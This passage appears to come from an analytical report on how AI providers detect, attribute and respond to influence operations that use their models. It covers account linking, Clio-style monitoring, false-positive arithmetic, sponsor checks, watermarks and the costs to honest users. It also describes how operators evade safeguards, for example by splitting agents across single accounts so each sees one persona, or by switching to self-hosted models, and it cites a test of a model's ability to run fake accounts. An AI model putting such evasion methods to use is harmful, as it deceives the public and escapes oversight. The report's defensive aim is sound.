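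That is fair about persuasion. Real operations often fail to attract an audience, and a simulated audience can't show whether a model would do better. But opening accounts, replacing banned ones and keeping to a schedule don't depend on persuading anyone, and the test is much better evidence that Mythos 5.1 can do those jobs. An operator who got hold of a similar model without safety training would need far fewer staff.

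It is reassuring that the normal versions refused, but these cases are easy because the instructions describe an astroturfing campaign or an attempt to inflame social divisions. An agent can also have access to evidence that a chatbot lacks, such as a browser logged in to forty accounts under different names. An operator can hide that evidence by giving each agent only one account, so that each is shown what looks like a single resident with an opinion about electricity prices.

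## What can a provider check across accounts and after publication?

A provider can often show that several accounts are working together, or that text from its model appeared online under false names, but it can rarely prove who paid for the text. In the published cases, investigators often learned about sponsors because operators had entered their own documents into the chat.

### From the first lead to the ban

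Anthropic found seven of the nine influence cases in its September report through automated detection or its own investigations. It trains its systems to notice the work that goes into a campaign. The other two cases began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Russian operator at the Central African radio station. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to the account writing the Kenyan tweets.

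Investigators next work out which accounts and websites belong together. The French agency's news sites looked unrelated, but their owner had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment, so Anthropic could connect them to one Claude account. The members of the exiled Iranian opposition group shared no account infrastructure, but they used the same AI agent and followed the same playbook.

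Similar requests alone are weak evidence that accounts are linked. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied a different kind of abuse, in which people use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. Khilar found that ordinary users coordinate too, as when hundreds of students ask about the same homework or companies send templated prompts from several accounts. A monitor that checks only the content of requests will therefore flag some of these groups. Khilar's method did much better when it started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, recovering 96% to 100% of the whole set, although the test gave it the campaign's size in advance.

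The same problem would arise if a trade union asked its members to write to a minister. Hundreds of accounts would request similar letters, and the provider could distinguish the members from sockpuppets only by other evidence, such as separate payment details and devices.

A person then has to decide whether the activity has an innocent explanation. The Malaysian platform, for example, presented itself as a tool against disinformation, and a reviewer had to look at what it did with its fake accounts. OpenAI's election statement mentions "clear review processes" but doesn't describe them.

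Investigators search for the text online to find out what happened to it. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output word for word. OpenAI recognised a No Bell article on a Ghanaian news site even though someone had removed the dashes to hide its AI origin, leaving a garbled sentence. But a match doesn't show how the text got there, and OpenAI could not establish how tweets from the Rybar-linked user reached the X accounts that posted them.

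Attribution, or identifying who is responsible, often depends on the operators' carelessness. The Iranian propagandists' documents had the names of state institutions in the footers. The UAE-linked operator gave Claude a file that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. The French agency left no such evidence about who was paying it, so Anthropic could name only the agency.

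In one of OpenAI's Chinese cases, an X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" network had shared images that also appeared in an earlier operation. OpenAI rightly decided this was not enough to prove a connection, because unrelated people who support the same cause often share the same images.

A provider can ban an account before finishing this step. Anthropic removed the Kenyan account without learning which organisation, if any, was behind it. After a ban, the company builds detection around the operator's habits because it expects some banned users to return under new names.

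Finally, Anthropic gives other companies what investigators call indicators, such as web domains, account names and hosting details. A social media company can use these to find fake accounts without reading anyone's conversations with Claude. But if a provider mistakenly listed a real local newspaper as fake, several companies might block it at once. Providers should state how confident they are in each indicator and send out corrections, and recipients should check the evidence themselves.

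### Clio and its successors

Investigators can't read millions of conversations, and most users would object if they tried. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that looks for patterns without showing most staff the conversations. Claude records features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. The system groups similar conversations, and Claude writes each group a title and summary that omit private details. The system then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. It drops any group with too few users or conversations.

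If a group of conversations has a title such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails", some safety staff can identify the accounts involved and review them. In September 2024 this helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similarly structured prompts. The same approach could catch an operator who asks for fifty invented residents one at a time.

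Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's older detection systems, which sometimes missed harmful text when a user asked Claude to translate it and sometimes flagged job seekers' CVs and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. Anthropic said at the time that it did not use Clio's results for automated enforcement.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's Safeguards team received the groups of conversations that suggested misuse, while the researchers saw only summaries and totals. This restriction protects users but makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody checks the summaries against the conversations.

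Those mistakes may make users look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to Claude slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A group labelled as astroturfing might turn out to be the union's letter-writing campaign, so a provider should always review the activity behind a label before banning anyone.

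Google has built a version with stronger privacy guarantees. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would be almost the same if any one record were missing. Google researchers later applied the method to requests for AI images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

A stronger privacy guarantee makes such a system less useful for catching a small operation. Differential privacy hides what any one record contributes, but an investigator may be looking for a single account. Minimum group sizes have a similar effect. Google's method could show that requests for political posts had doubled in a month, but a provider would need other tools to find the French agency.

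Weaker privacy guarantees can expose users' information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with made-up medical conversations and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of them. Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to attack the data from its pilot, and the team could not identify any users. The results are compatible because the Imperial team worked from finished summaries, while Annamalai and colleagues assumed an attacker who could also add conversations to the system. Anthropic considers that attack impractical on its real service.

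### Why most flags are wrong

Influence operations are rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to operations. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It will flag 95 operation accounts and about 5,000 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the accounts it flags will belong to operations.

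If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag, checking them all will take about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. If the provider skips the review and bans everyone the detector flags, it will ban more than 50 honest customers for each account that belongs to an operation.

A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the provider also checks whether text from a flagged account has appeared on social media under several unrelated names, and that this check catches 80% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The table shows what happens if the provider acts only when both signals flag an account, and if it has a good tip instead.

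| Evidence | Operation accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Detector and an independent second signal | 76 | About 50 | 60% |
| Detector and a related second signal | 76 | About 500 | 13% |
| Detector, after a tip narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, 50 of them from operations | About 48 | About 5 | 91% |

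The second row applies only if the two signals' errors are unrelated, which often won't be the case. A public relations firm may write posts in batches and publish them for several clients, which would trigger both signals. If 10% of the honest accounts that the detector flags also fail the second check, about 500 remain flagged, as in the third row. Combining two signals of bulk writing is therefore much less useful than combining one of them with a different kind of signal, such as a profile photo that belongs to somebody else.

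As the last row shows, tips are valuable because they let the provider run the same detector on a group in which operations are common. Requiring two signals means the provider misses 24 operation accounts instead of five. Those extra misses seem acceptable when the provider is deciding whether to ban an account, but not when it is deciding whether to look more closely.

Real detectors may produce more false alarms than this invented one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity for signs of hacking. When allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. The test covered cyberattacks, not influence operations, and counted false alarms by session rather than by account. But if a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the honest accounts in the example,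 it would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

### Can a provider check who is paying?

None of these signals identifies a sponsor, so for version C, the op-ed by the secretly paid professor, a provider would need to check the sponsorship itself. Each way of checking proves something narrower, and none proves who paid.

| Check | What it proves | How it fails | Who bears the burden |
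|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement naming the client | What the customer claimed | The customer lies | Agencies with many clients |
| Identity check for high-volume users | Who opened the account | A real person fronts for a hidden sponsor | People without documents, and anonymous critics |
| Register of lobbyists or foreign agents | That someone declared a client | Undeclared clients don't appear | Small groups, and critics whom a government calls foreign agents |
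| Required disclosure line | That the draft had a disclosure | The user deletes or falsifies it | Writers with nothing to disclose |
| Audit of published text | What appeared, and under whose name | It misses private messages and heavily edited text | Anonymous authors |

A signed statement about who the client is can be useful even though liars will sign it. Suppose the utility's agency states that the utility is its client, and the op-ed then appears under the professor's name with no mention of the utility. The agency can't claim it didn't know who the sponsor was. A private citizen could answer "nobody is paying me" without giving a name.

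A provider can also check who its users are. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity. Its help page, copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), lists preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and meeting legal obligations as the reasons. According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the company planned to start requesting photo ID and a selfie in July when it suspected abuse or an underage user. Corporate customers and people who connect their own software to Claude were exempt.

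That exemption covers some of the most likely high-volume operators. The Bangladeshi operator's fake-news program, for example, connected directly to Claude. Even without the exemption, an identity check on the French agency would have confirmed that it was a real advertising company in France without revealing the agency's customers to Anthropic.

A register works well when it contains the exact information a provider needs. OpenAI offers voting-system manufacturers special access to its models for cyber defence if they are registered with the US Election Assistance Commission, and it can check the list to see whether a manufacturer is registered. A lobbying register can confirm a client that a firm has declared, as Clock Tower X's filings do for Israel, but it can't rule out undeclared clients. The professor would probably not appear on a lobbying register, but absence is not evidence of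 deceit, since most people who write about electricity prices have no reason to register.

A disclosure line is easy to remove, so it has little effect without an audit. Suppose the utility drafts the op-ed from its business account, and Claude adds a line disclosing the utility's fee to the professor. If an audit later found the op-ed in a newspaper under the professor's name and without that line, that would be good evidence of a hidden sponsor. If the professor had instead drafted the same op-ed from a personal account and never mentioned the fee, the audit would find only a professor's op-ed under that professor's name.

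A mismatch between the customer and the byline isn't enough by itself to show deception either. Ghostwriters and press officers routinely write for other people, so the sensible response is to ask the customer about it. Audits also require the provider to keep users' text and compare it with what people publish, which is much more intrusive than asking a business to name its client. A provider could reduce the intrusion by auditing only accounts that were already suspect based on other evidence.

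### What a watermark can prove

OpenAI's election statement describes two methods for identifying AI-generated images. One is SynthID, a hidden watermark that software can detect and that can survive screenshots. The other follows the C2PA standard, which attaches signed information about where an image came from. OpenAI has also previewed a public tool that checks images for both. The statement describes no equivalent for text.

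A text watermark would have to be a pattern in the model's choice of words, and even a perfect one would show only that a particular model had written the text. The utility's signed op-ed and the professor's secretly funded one could have the same watermark, so a reader who detected it would not learn about the fee. A pensioner's letter that Claude had helped to write would have it too. An operator could also remove the watermark by rewriting the text, or avoid it by using another model.

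Signed information can hold more detail than a watermark can, so it could include a sponsor's name. But the signature would prove only that nobody had changed the information since it was entered. If the utility's agency entered "no sponsor", the signature would still be valid even though the statement was false.

A provider could instead give each account its own watermark and use it to trace a published text to the person who requested it. This would make sockpuppets much easier to connect. It would also let the provider, or a government that could compel it, find out who wrote an unsigned leaflet.

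### The cost to honest users

Monitoring for influence operations requires monitoring political speech. In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used Clio to look for groups of conversations about politics and voting. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, consisting of warnings and some bans. Most of the violations involved political campaigning, which Anthropic now allows if it is honest. Better monitoring would have caught more of those campaigners, so a provider should be confident in a rule before building tools to enforce it.

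People may also write less freely if they think someone is watching. A councillor drafting a speech against a local employer might reasonably worry about who could read the notes. Summaries that hide individual users reduce this worry, but safety staff must still be able to identify some accounts in order to ban them.

Dissidents face a more serious risk, because their precautions resemble an influence operator's. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian state propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. An Iranian dissident would have to do the same to use Claude. An automated system could easily group the dissident with the propagandists, and an identity check would then require the dissident to reveal the information they most need to hide.

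The blog post on Anthropic's identity checks also reports that the company may now give the police personal information and conversations on a "good faith belief", without a court order. If that is right, users in danger depend heavily on Anthropic's judgement about which requests to honour. The safest protection is to collect less, for example by recording that a user has passed a check and then deleting the documents.

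Mistaken bans are harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%.

These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often Anthropic mistakes an advocate for someone running an influence operation. The rise could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it got better at correcting them. The 11% success rate for appeals can't be applied to all bans, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal, though, and some honest users surely gave up without appealing.

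Users can't appeal effectively if they don't know what they are accused of. A residents' association can't explain why its letters look alike if the provider mentions only "a violation of our policies". The provider could name the rule and describe the general pattern without revealing its detection methods. Appeals also need quick decisions, because restoring the account after the vote on the price cap would be too late. Anthropic could also publish separate appeal figures for influence operations, so that outsiders could see whether political users fare worse than others.

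### When operators run their own models

An operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer escapes all these checks, from signed statements to bans. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two downloadable Chinese models. OpenAI could not confirm the claim.

However, operators rarely seem to move everything at once. The No Bell user worked with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The law enforcement user asked ChatGPT only to polish a progress report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the report included a hashtag. OpenAI found that hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that its own models had apparently not written. A few promotional posts also led OpenAI to the International Burke Institute's much larger collection of copied articles. A provider that sees only a small part of an operation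 may still be able to expose the rest.

Social media companies can also act without knowing which model wrote a post. The same user reported that the companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. They can still detect false identities and coordinated posting when the text comes from a private computer. As more operators leave their services, AI providers will have fewer leads to offer, which is a good reason to quickly share what they find, while an operator's accounts and websites are still in use.

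An organisation with hundreds of staff can move from a provider's models to ones it runs itself. One person in rural Bangladesh would find that harder, though companies that host downloadable models could do most of the work of running one. Strict checks by the main providers are therefore likely to stop small operators more often than they stop governments.

Displacement also means that a provider can't measure success only by how many operation accounts disappear. Suppose it introduces identity checks and 80 of its 100 operation accounts disappear. If the people running 70 of them switch to other models, the checks have stopped only ten, and every honest customer who stays must hand over identity documents.
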